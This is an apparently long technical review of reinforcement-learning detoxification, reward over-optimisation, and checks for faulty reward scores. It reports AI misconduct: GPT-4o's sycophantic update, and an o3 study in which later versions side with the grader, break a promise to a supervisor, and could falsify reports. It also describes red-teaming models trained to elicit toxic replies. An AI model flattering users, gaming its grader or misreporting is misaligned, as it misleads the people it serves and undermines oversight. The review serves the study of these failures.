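A policy can also get a good toxicity score by refusing requests. When the researchers skipped the training on human rewrites and used reinforcement learning alone, the policy refused 99 of the 671 requests. The researchers counted every refusal as a failure when they graded the policy, so refusing could not improve its results.

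How a metric combines its parts also matters. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* describes a competition score that multiplies each text's non-toxicity, similarity and fluency, then averages the products. An unchanged insult scores close to zero even though it matches the original, and the remark about the weather scores at most 0.1. A weighted sum would let a high score on one part make up for a low score on another.

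Rewarding similarity to the input makes sense for rewriting but not for conversation. The shop's customer wants to know when the refund will arrive, but a policy rewarded for similarity to the complaint would score well by politely repeating it: "Your refund is six weeks late and you are unhappy with our staff." A chatbot needs a reward for answering the question, which is harder to measure.

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rewriting toxic text before it is used for training. Software writes several polite versions of each text and keeps the one with the best weighted sum of non-toxicity and similarity to the original. The researchers then train other models on the results. For one version of GPT-2, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.42 to 0.18. They used the same classifier, Detoxify, to score toxicity when selecting the rewrites and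 when testing the trained models. The other tests they list for the trained models cover language modelling and knowledge, but not relevance to the prompt.

Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) estimates how small changes to the prompt's numerical representation would affect the toxicity of the continuation, then adjusts the representation to make the continuation less toxic. The result still depends on the toxicity scorer.

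In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) asked 31 people to compare two ways of rewriting 60 texts. The same language model, without any extra training, either changed only the marked toxic phrases or rewrote the whole sentence. Raters preferred the full rewrite for 39 texts and the local edit for 15, with no clear winner for 6. Among the milder texts, they preferred the full rewrite for 26 and the local edit for 1, but the stronger texts split 13 to 14.

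When raters preferred the local edit, their most common reason was that the full rewrite had changed too much. When they preferred the full rewrite, it was that the local edit had left harm in place. Anyone designing a single score has to decide in advance how much weight to give each fault. On the 30 texts with automatic scores, local edits averaged 0.911 for similarity and 0.424 for toxicity reduction, while full rewrites averaged 0.862 and 0.527. With a weight of $\lambda$ on toxicity reduction and $1-\lambda$ on similarity, local edits have the higher average score when $\lambda$ is below about 0.32, and full rewrites when it is above. In text-by-text comparisons, local edits won 87% of the time when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity did.

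Using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem. Park had GPT-4o and a smaller version of it judge the same 60 pairs. Both preferred full rewrites overall, as people did, but neither reproduced the difference people showed between mild and strong texts. Both models are old, so newer ones might do better.

### Human ratings after strong detoxification

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) contains the most thorough comparison of toxicity scores with human ratings after detoxification. It is older than any of these experiments and used no reinforcement learning. It tested three detoxification methods, alone and in combination, on a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

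The first method filtered the training data with Perspective, at increasingly strict thresholds. The strictest removed every document that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection. The second method filtered outputs. It generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, it returned the lowest-scoring of the four. The third method, steering, adjusted the model's internal activations as it wrote so that a small classifier would predict less toxicity.

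With all three methods together, the probability of toxicity, as measured by Perspective, fell from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones. Welbl and colleagues had also used Perspective to filter the training data, but they chose a different classifier for the outputs so that this step wouldn't optimise Perspective's score directly.

They then showed people 300 continuations from each version of the model, and at least three people rated each continuation. Raters saw the prompt but judged only what the continuation added. For instance, after the prompt "Poor people don't deserve to live in", the continuation "nice houses" is toxic but "squalor" is not. Text with high toxicity scores was rare after detoxification, so the researchers included more of it in the sample and reweighted the ratings to correct for this.

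Human-rated toxicity also fell, and versions with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings. This is good evidence that the methods reduced toxicity itself, not just the score. The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The instructions left several things unclear, including how to rate sarcasm, quoted abuse and text that barely made sense.

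Among continuations that scored above 0.75, however, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, raters judged most of these continuations non-toxic. The estimate for the full combination is very uncertain, because only three of its rated samples scored that high.

The seven published false positives include a description of a beer, a passage about oysters and an advertisement for double bass lessons. Five of them contain a word such as "spiciness", "spiculatus" or "spiccato", which begins with the letters of an ethnic slur. This may be why they scored up to 0.95. Faal and colleagues cut off continuations after 20 tokens, which can cause similar errors when it leaves only part of a word.

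Words for minority groups were also common among the flagged texts. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such outputs after the strictest data filtering. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

One of the researchers read 50 of these texts at random and judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear. The share containing "gay" could have risen even if the model didn't write the word more often. Suppose 1,000 flagged texts include 41 with the word. If those 41 remain and the other 959 fall to 95, the share rises from 4.1% to 30%. The published measures count prompts with at least one flagged continuation, so readers can't tell from them whether the number of other flagged texts fell that much.

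### Whether the text stayed on topic

Raters also judged whether each continuation matched the prompt in topic and style. The average score was 0.92 for the original model and between 0.89 and 0.96 for the detoxified ones. The lowest score came from combining the strictest data filter with output filtering. If we treat the ratings as simple proportions from 300 samples, the standard error of the difference between 0.92 and 0.89 is about 0.024. The drop could therefore be chance, but the data are also compatible with a true drop of 7 percentage points.

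The highest figures, 0.94 and 0.96, came from versions with steering, which sometimes produces very repetitive text. Welbl and colleagues removed the most repetitive samples before showing the rest to raters, so these two figures cover only the less repetitive outputs.

Three pairs of samples show how a continuation can change the subject and stay coherent. One prompt, which seems to come from a political text, is about what will happen to "the 99%". The original model wrote that they would be the losers, which Perspective scored at 0.71. After strict data filtering, the model wrote that they would be able to get an Apple Watch, then described a conference for software developers. This continuation scored 0.08. But these examples were selected, and the average ratings suggest that such changes of subject were not much more common after detoxification.

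This result is reassuring about filtering, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Choosing among four continuations can make any text at most four times as likely, so it moves the model by a KL distance of at most $\log 4$, or 1.4. Faal and colleagues aimed for a KL distance of 18. The output filter could hardly have made a rare way of evading the toxicity score common, but their training could have. The data filters changed the model more than the output filter did, but they didn't reward it for anything it wrote.

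### Lost text about and by minorities

Detoxification also made the models worse at predicting ordinary human writing. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each correct token. The strictest data filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 16%. On the most toxic documents, the loss rose by 0.9 and the typical probability fell by about 59%. This larger change is partly intended, because a model that has learned to avoid toxic text should assign it a lower probability.

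The increase was larger for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors, although the original model had predicted both almost equally well. It was also larger for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. It was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, even though the original model had predicted that text better than text about European Americans. The original model's performance alone would therefore not have shown which groups would be affected most.

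The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. The filter is a likely cause, since Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. The low threshold made this worse. The strictest filter removed 78% of all training documents, although only 0.6% scored 0.5 or more, so most of the removed text was unlikely to be toxic by Perspective's scores.

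Automatic scores were also misleading about the model's responses to different dialects. After strict filtering, the probability of toxicity according to Perspective was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for the others. Human raters put average toxicity at 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. With only 100 samples for each, the human ratings are too close to distinguish, but they don't support the difference in Perspective's scores.

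A small change in loss doesn't prove that coverage is intact. An output filter could let through only one in 100 million texts about female actors, so that users would almost never see one. But because the filter acts once per document, it would raise the loss per token on a 100-token document by at most $\log(10^8)/100$, or 0.18. Welbl and colleagues prove this bound and recommend treating a large rise in loss as a sign of bias, but not taking a small rise as evidence that there is none.

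Faal and colleagues designed their reward model to prevent this kind of harm. They tested it by measuring the toxicity and perplexity of text that their policy generated from prompts about different groups. They didn't test how well the policy predicts text that people have written about or within those groups, so their results don't show whether they avoided the loss of coverage.

### Why false positives come to dominate

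As the estimate for Faal and colleagues' classifier showed, when toxic texts become rare, false alarms make up most of the texts a scorer flags, even if its error rates stay the same. Welbl and colleagues' false positives could therefore have arisen without reward hacking.

In a hypothetical experiment, a scorer that flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of non-toxic ones evaluates 10,000 texts from a model before and after detoxification.

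| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that are toxic | 10% | 0.5% |
| Toxic texts flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 45 of 50 |
| Non-toxic texts flagged | 180 of 9,000 | 199 of 9,950 |
| Share of flagged texts that are toxic | 83% | 18% |

The score understates how much the model has improved. Flagged texts fall by 77%, from 1,080 to 244, while toxic texts fall by 95%.

The 2% is only for illustration, and Welbl and colleagues' most detoxified models must have had a much lower rate on non-toxic prompts. The share of flagged texts that are toxic depends on how the rate of false alarms compares with the share of all texts that are toxic. If both were a hundred times lower than in the second column, about 18% of flagged texts would still be toxic.

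The false positives are harmless texts with bad scores, so a policy earns less reward for them than it should. Reward hacking involves the opposite error, in which a policy writes text that people dislike but the scorer passes. To find that error, raters have to read texts with good scores.

Suppose a second model has learned to insult people in ways the scorer usually misses. The table compares it with the model that has actually become less toxic.

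| | Honest improvement | Hidden toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that are toxic | 0.5% | 5% |
| Share of toxic texts flagged | 90% | 10% |
| Share of all texts flagged | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Share of flagged texts that are toxic | 18% | 21% |
| Share of unflagged texts that are toxic | 0.05% | 4.6% |

The scorer flags the same share of texts from both models, and raters who read only the flagged texts would find them about equally toxic. But if raters read 100 random unflagged texts from each model, they would probably find no toxic ones from the first model and would find four or five on average from the second, with a less than 1% chance of finding none.

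Welbl and colleagues' human ratings are evidence against their models producing toxicity that Perspective missed. About 70% of the rated samples came from the lower half of the score range, and the reweighting counted such texts in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary output. If the methods had shifted toxicity into forms that Perspective missed, the average human rating would not have fallen along with the Perspective score.

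For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence would be stronger if raters judged low-scoring texts from several points in the run. If the policy were reward hacking, the reward would keep rising while human-rated toxicity stopped falling or rose. It would also help to train a second policy against a different scorer. If each policy's text gets a low toxicity score only from the scorer it was trained against, the policies have learned the scorers' individual errors.

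None of these ratings would show whether a policy changes the subject. To detect that, raters have to see the prompt and judge relevance separately, at several points in the training run. Lu and colleagues came closest by asking raters about topicality, but they published those ratings only for the finished model, not for the version trained only on the best-scoring texts, which had the lowest toxicity and the most repetitive output.

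## Training runs and releases that went off-topic or to extremes

Researchers rarely ask raters to assess a policy that has plainly gone wrong. Most reports of such policies are anecdotes, single figures in appendices or companies' explanations of their own mistakes, so their quality varies more than that of controlled experiments. Most involve properties other than toxicity.

### Off-topic and formulaic text

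*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, is the source of an often-repeated story that its writer heard from Paul Christiano. While Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers there accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the model then continued every story until it reached a wedding party. It usually got there by plausible steps, but at least once it broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

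Weddings are happy events, so the reward model's high scores for them were correct. The main failure was that nothing in the reward kept the story on its subject. The reward model may still be why the stories turned to weddings in particular. If it gave a wedding a higher probability of being positive than a reunion or a good meal, a wedding would score highest however the story began.

This is weak evidence. The account is second-hand, gives no settings or samples, and covers only prompts from fiction. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't investigate further. The wedding story is still easy to believe, because Christiano co-wrote the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, whose policy for cheerful fiction also gave nearly the same continuation to different openings once they removed the KL penalty.

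The post also shows that repetitive output alone doesn't prove that a policy has exploited a reward, though people can easily assume it does. It is mainly about text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model that answered questions such as "are bugs real?" with almost the same paragraph each time, saying that there is no one answer. For months, the writer and dozens of other people assumed that reinforcement learning from human feedback was the cause. The writer then learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had used a different training method.

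The post also describes a case from OpenAI's work on summaries, which is much better documented than the wedding story because OpenAI published the samples. A policy over-optimised against a reward model for summary quality wrote almost every summary to one template and used non-words such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". People are unlikely to prefer such summaries, so the reward model was probably extrapolating badly to text unlike its training examples.

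Bai and colleagues reported a milder problem in their work on Constitutional AI. When they over-trained their assistant, it began to give stock reassurances. Each reassurance may well deserve a high score for harmlessness, but the repetition is a fault. A reward that scores one reply at a time can't detect it, because the thousandth identical reassurance gets the same score as the first. Adding another scorer for single replies wouldn't fully correct this omission, because the reward would have to compare replies to different prompts.

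Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that learned during its own training to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy then apologised persistently, and the run collapsed. The account consists of one captioned diagram in an appendix, which doesn't show how often the policy apologised or how much reward an apology earned.

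A toxicity classifier trained on forum comments could learn to treat "sorry" as a sign of non-toxic text, because people who insult others online seldom apologise in the same comment. A shop's chatbot trained on the classifier's scores might then apologise to a customer who had only asked about opening hours.

### Summaries that lose their emotion

Drift can also be too gradual to notice in a single reply. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, then measured how much the sentiment of the summaries varied. Lower variance means the summaries are more similar in tone. The variance was 0.210 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it was 0.184 with a KL coefficient of 0.05, 0.121 with 0.1 and 0.073 with 0.2.

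Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which is hard to accept because the penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model. A stronger penalty should therefore bring the variance back towards 0.210, but in their results it moves the variance further away. They also write that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the pressure against emotional words. In their table, though, 82% is the share of the penalty's own effect on those words that was negative, compared with 58% for the reward model's effect. The table doesn't compare the sizes of the two effects.

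Their human ratings are better evidence that the drift happened. Three annotators judged 50 pairs of summaries, and the average rating fell from 3.4 before reinforcement learning to 2.1 after it, where lower means more neutral. The sample is small, but the difference is large and the annotators agreed fairly well.

The cause is uncertain. The reward model may have given no credit for preserving the tone of the original, which would be omission, or it may have scored emotional summaries lower than equally good neutral ones, which would be mismeasurement.

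### Maximising toxicity, with and without a clamp

Some researchers train models to produce toxic text to test safeguards. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, a model with 8 billion parameters first criticised and rewrote its own replies four times to make them more toxic. Toxicity rose in every round. Coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.10 in the first round to 3.05 in the third, then fell in the fourth. The rise and fall in coherence resembles Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves, although the rewriting involved no reinforcement learning.

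The researchers then trained a policy against a reward model for toxicity and coherence. The policy increasingly wrote about a few subjects that earned high rewards. In one published example, when asked for help with one kind of wrongdoing, it wrote repetitively about other kinds.

The paper attributes this to extreme scores for toxic keywords, which would mean the reward model mismeasured toxicity. The reward may also have omitted relevance to the prompt. The published formula gives the reward model only the reply, and if the code did the same, the reward couldn't penalise a change of subject.

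Their remedy, probability clamping, changes how the reward model learns and places no direct limit on the reward. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the preferred reply beats the other one. The clamped loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(\min(\max(P,\;0.4),\;0.6)\big)$$

Without the clamp, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss. With the clamp, the loss stops falling at $P = 0.6$, when the preferred reply scores 0.41 points higher. Beyond that point, the pair no longer affects training, so training pushes the reward model less toward extreme scores.

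The paper argues that the clamp prevents the gradient from vanishing. Taken literally, though, the formula makes the gradient exactly zero whenever $P$ is outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The reward model therefore stops learning even from pairs it gets badly wrong, where it scores the worse reply more than 0.41 points above the better one.

| Measure | No clamp | Clamp at 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
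| Coherence | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| Diversity | 3.83 | 5.46 |
| Toxicity and coherence combined | 2.81 | 3.00 |

The clamp raised coherence by 15% and diversity by 43% without making the text less toxic. Average toxicity works out at about 2.8 without the clamp and 2.9 with it, based on the combined score, which weights toxicity at 0.7 and coherence at 0.3.

The paper calls the result without the clamp a collapse, which seems too strong. That policy still scored higher on coherence than both the original model and the model that reinforcement learning started from. The judge was not independent, because the same 70-billion-parameter model had ranked the replies used to train the reward model.

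It is also unclear why the clamp helped. Shrinking the differences in reward has the same effect as raising $\beta$, unless the software rescales the rewards. A stronger KL penalty might therefore have worked as well, but the published comparison covers only different clamp widths. The paper's formula measures the KL distance from the previous version of the policy, so the penalty limits each step but lets the policy move far from the starting model over many steps.

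A KL penalty doesn't always preserve variety. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied models that write prompts to provoke toxic replies from another model. The reward is a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic, and the standard objective includes a KL penalty. They found that existing methods often converged on a small set of similar prompts or produced varied prompts that didn't work.

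Theory doesn't fully predict this loss of variety. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward, which leaves some probability on every good prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a model to write prompts in proportion to their reward, then trained a fresh copy on the best prompts it had found. The resulting attacks were more varied and more effective, so at least part of the collapse seems to come from the learning algorithm rather than the objective.

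If the classifier labeled polite refusals as toxic, the attacking model would get a high reward for prompts that had failed to elicit toxic text.

### Two rewards that changed ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

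OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.5 lower on predicted thumbs-up ratings. The honest reply has the higher total only if the weight on the ratings is below 0.6. Above that, training favours flattery.

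The new reward measured the wrong thing, because a thumbs-up records how the user feels about a reply at the time, not whether it helps. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The tests before release had similar weaknesses. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI told testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users liked it in trials comparing it with the existing version, and OpenAI released it. Those trials, like the new reward, largely measured users' immediate approval, so they were unlikely to expose the reward's fault.

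Users complained about the behaviour and OpenAI confirmed it, so there is little doubt that it occurred. The explanation depends on OpenAI's own analysis, which outsiders can't check by repeating the training.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traced this partly to its training for "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The reward for this personality had unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures.

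The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses did. The other third of the mentions came from responses without this personality, because a feedback loop during training had spread them beyond it. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

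Of the rewards used in released systems, the one behind the goblin mentions is the closest to a single-property reward, and it too measured the wrong thing. The evidence is fairly strong, because mentions of goblins are easy to count and OpenAI could examine the reward directly. The habit was mostly harmless, but the effects of a toxicity reward could spread in the same way. If a shop applied such a reward only to conversations with angry customers, it might still change how the chatbot answered everyone else.

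### Models that side with their grader

A policy can drift towards topics such as weddings or goblins without having any beliefs about how it is scored. More capable models can also form beliefs about how their work will be graded and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it during the training of OpenAI's o3.

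Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs that the two differed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, and that users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

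Both copies then did the same coding tasks. Let $p_1$ be the share of solutions in a given style from the copy whose documents said that the grader wanted it, and $p_2$ the share from the copy whose documents said that the other party did. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties because, in earlier tests that described only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

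Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the results changed little during training. The tendency to follow the grader rose clearly in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

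Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
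|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Results were similar in a test where the model could falsify a report. Models trained to cheat on coding tests also sided more with the grader on coding style. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

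A model could learn reward-seeking even from a perfectly accurate grader, so it is not a fourth kind of scoring error. But it could make scoring errors more dangerous. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only after the policy happens to write it, whereas a policy that reasons about its scorer might find a weakness without first hitting on it by chance.

These controlled experiments are much stronger evidence than an anecdote, but the o3 results cover only one training run. Either set of documents also had the unintended effect of making the early version of o3 break its promise much less often, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. None of the tests involved toxicity, and the small GPT-2 models in the detoxification experiments are unlikely to have had any useful beliefs about a grader.

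### Runs without a visible collapse

These cases can't show how often training goes wrong. People retell unusual failures, such as the model that always wrote about weddings, rather than runs that made a model slightly better at summarising. Nobody counts those ordinary runs, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

Many runs with a KL penalty do improve the model. Huang and colleagues trained several policies against an unchanged reward model as baselines for their own method. On summaries, the win rate rose from 42% to about 75%. On general chat, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.5% to about 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 22.9% to about 29% for one with 8 billion. These results are persuasive because Huang and colleagues had no reason to overstate the performance of methods they wanted to beat. However, language models, not people, judged the comparisons.

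Even these runs showed some drift. The smaller model's replies became 36% to 43% longer with the two standard algorithms, while its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, hardly changed. Wang and colleagues write that large models rarely collapse completely and more often learn to look good in evaluations without doing what the designer wanted.

The KL penalty does little to prevent small habits of this kind. Suppose the starting model mentions goblins in one reply in 1,000, and the trained policy does so in one in 100. If nothing else changes, this tenfold increase adds only 0.014 to the KL distance, which reached about 10 in Ziegler and colleagues' run for cheerful text. A designer who only monitors the KL distance and looks for gibberish will miss the change.

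## Checks that reveal a wrong score

A designer can check for wrong scores before training, during the run and on the finished policy. Early checks are cheap, but they cover only texts the designer thought of or the starting model writes. Later checks cost more but use the text customers would receive. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a small project.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
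|---|---|---|---|
| Texts whose order is known | Mismeasurement on everyday text | Kinds of toxicity nobody wrote down | A day or two of writing |
| Pairs that differ in one respect | Bias against identity terms and quoted insults | Groups and phrasings without a pair | Another day |
| Control replies | Omission, and extrapolation to odd text | Errors on more natural replies | An hour or two |
| Swap test | Omission of relevance | Stock replies that suit any prompt | Minutes of computing |
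| Best-of-n rehearsal | All three failures, within the starting model's reach | Text that the starting model almost never writes | Hours of computing and several hundred ratings |
| Curves and reading during training | Drift while the designer can still stop it | Habits that nobody counts or notices | An hour of reading per evaluation |
| Blind human ratings afterwards | All three failures | Failures too rare for the sample | Around a thousand ratings |

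### Texts whose order is known

The designer writes roughly 50 groups of replies, each running from harmless to abusive. For a customer whose refund is late, one group could be "Your refund will arrive on Friday," "You should have read our policy first" and "Only an idiot would miss the refund page." Three people order each group without seeing the designer's order, and the designer drops any group on which they disagree. The scorer should put the replies in each remaining group in the same order as the people did.

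With three replies per group, 50 groups give 150 pairs. If the scorer orders 90% of them correctly, the standard error is at least 2.4 percentage points, so the test can't tell two good scorers apart. The list of errors is more useful than the percentage. If most of the errors involve calm contempt, the scorer has probably learned to detect abusive vocabulary. Some groups should contain hostility that can be recognised only with background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech and recognised antisemitism only at a very basic level.

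Other pairs differ in only one respect. "My gay neighbour is waiting for a refund" and "My tall neighbour is waiting for a refund" should get almost the same toxicity score. "Calling customers idiots is unacceptable" and "Our customers are idiots" should get very different ones, because the first condemns the insult and the second makes it.

How close two replies' rewards must be depends on $\beta$, because a reward difference of $g$ multiplies the odds of one reply over the other by $e^{g/\beta}$. If the designer will accept at most a doubling of the odds, $g$ can be at most $\beta\log 2$. That is about 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.007 at $\beta = 0.01$, so the same scorer can pass at one setting and fail at another.

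### Control replies and the swap test

The control set contains replies that no customer would want:

- an empty reply and a single full stop
- "thank you" repeated thirty times, with and without an insult in the middle
- a good answer with its words in random order
- the polite reply about tulips
- "Thank you for your message. We value your feedback."
- the customer's complaint, politely repeated back

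A toxicity scorer should pass most of these responses, since only the one with the insult is toxic. The designer therefore has to score them with the complete reward, including any length rule or format penalty, and compare each with a good answer to the same prompt. If the response about tulips scores as high as the answer that gives the refund date, the objective omits relevance, no matter how accurate the toxicity scorer is.

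A reply about tulips is an easy test for any measure of relevance. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses harder ones. A language model slightly altered a user's question, and the benchmark used answers to the altered question as off-topic replies to the original. For the shop customer whose refund is late, an off-topic reply could be an answer about how to return a parcel.

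In the swap test, the designer scores every reply twice, once with its own prompt and once with another customer's. A toxicity scorer that reads only the reply gives the same score both times. That is correct for toxicity, but it shows that relevance needs its own measure. The designer should then run the swap test on that measure, which should score each reply higher with its own prompt.

### Best-of-n as a rehearsal

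Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n replies, so it can show what the reward favours before the designer starts a training run. The designer collects 200 real prompts, has the starting model write 256 replies to each, and scores all 51,200. The designer then splits the same replies into smaller groups to get results for smaller n. People rate the selected replies at n = 1, 16 and 256 for toxicity and, separately, for whether they answer the customer.

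It makes sense to raise n, the number of replies sampled, in multiples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that if scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n replies scores on average at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. This bound is 2.4 for n = 16 and 3.3 for n = 256, so adding a few more replies to a large group barely changes it.

Human raters can check the scores of replies that the scorer picked as the best of n samples. If the raters disagree with the scorer even at n = 1, that points to mismeasurement. If they disagree only at n = 256, that points to bad extrapolation. If they agree throughout but fewer replies answer the question as n grows, the objective leaves out whether a reply answers the question.

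A reward model that chooses badly among finished replies needs repair, but choosing well doesn't guarantee that it will work in training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies. They then trained policies against 17 reward models. Among those with decent benchmark scores, a higher score did not mean a better policy. The trained policies did much worse when they and the reward model came from different base models, a problem that choosing among finished replies would not have revealed.

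The size of the differences between scores matters only in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly is optimal for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n replies, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. One reason is that reinforcement learning needs score differences large enough to learn from.

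### Curves, reading and stopping rules

During training, the designer evaluates the policy on the same few hundred prompts at regular intervals and plots the reward, an independent scorer's rating, relevance, reply length, diversity and KL distance together. If reward rises while relevance falls, the policy may be raising its score by leaving things out. A sudden change in length often explains a jump in reward. Falling diversity can reveal the drift Wang and colleagues describe towards a narrow set of safe but unhelpful replies.

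*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the reward and a held-out scorer's score as a measure of over-optimisation. The gap is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. One way to do this is to subtract each scorer's mean on the starting model's replies from its scores, then divide by its standard deviation on those same replies.

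A single held-out curve can still miss a fault. *CriticHack* (2026) reports cases in which robot policies trained on visual rewards succeeded more often overall while one type of failure became more common. For a chatbot, the designer can plot separate counts of refusals, apologies, identity terms and replies that give no date.

Automatic counts miss faults that nobody expected, so someone should read the 20 highest-scoring replies and 20 random ones at every evaluation. The highest-scoring replies suggest which behaviors the policy will produce more often as training continues, and the random ones show how common those behaviors already are.

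The designer should also set the stopping rule in advance, because anyone watching a rising reward can find a reason to wait for one more evaluation. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule that stops a run after two consecutive declines in a held-out evaluation and keeps the best saved version. The paper compares this rule with two simpler ones.

| Rule | Over-optimising runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
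|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point in the run | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Frequent evaluation mattered too. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%.

The simulation makes the rule look more reliable than it is, because its healthy runs keep improving until the end. A real run may level off, and three noisy measurements of an unchanged quantity will be in descending order one time in six by chance. A safer rule also requires the total decline to exceed twice its standard error. The rule should be applied to only one or two curves chosen beforehand, since watching six curves over 20 evaluations would produce many false alarms.

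Using the independent scorer to choose the best saved version is a mild form of best-of-n, so the final judgement needs evidence that was not used to make that choice.

### When agreement between scorers means little

A second scorer trained on the same labels tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose two scorers each miss 10% of toxic replies. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the toxic replies that the first misses. If their errors on toxic replies have a correlation of $\rho$, that share is $0.1 + 0.9\rho$, or 55% at $\rho = 0.5$. Training a model against the first scorer makes this worse, because the toxic replies that remain are mostly ones the first scorer passes.

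Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations between language models used as judges. They summarise a panel of $n$ judges by the number of independent judges that would carry the same statistical information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

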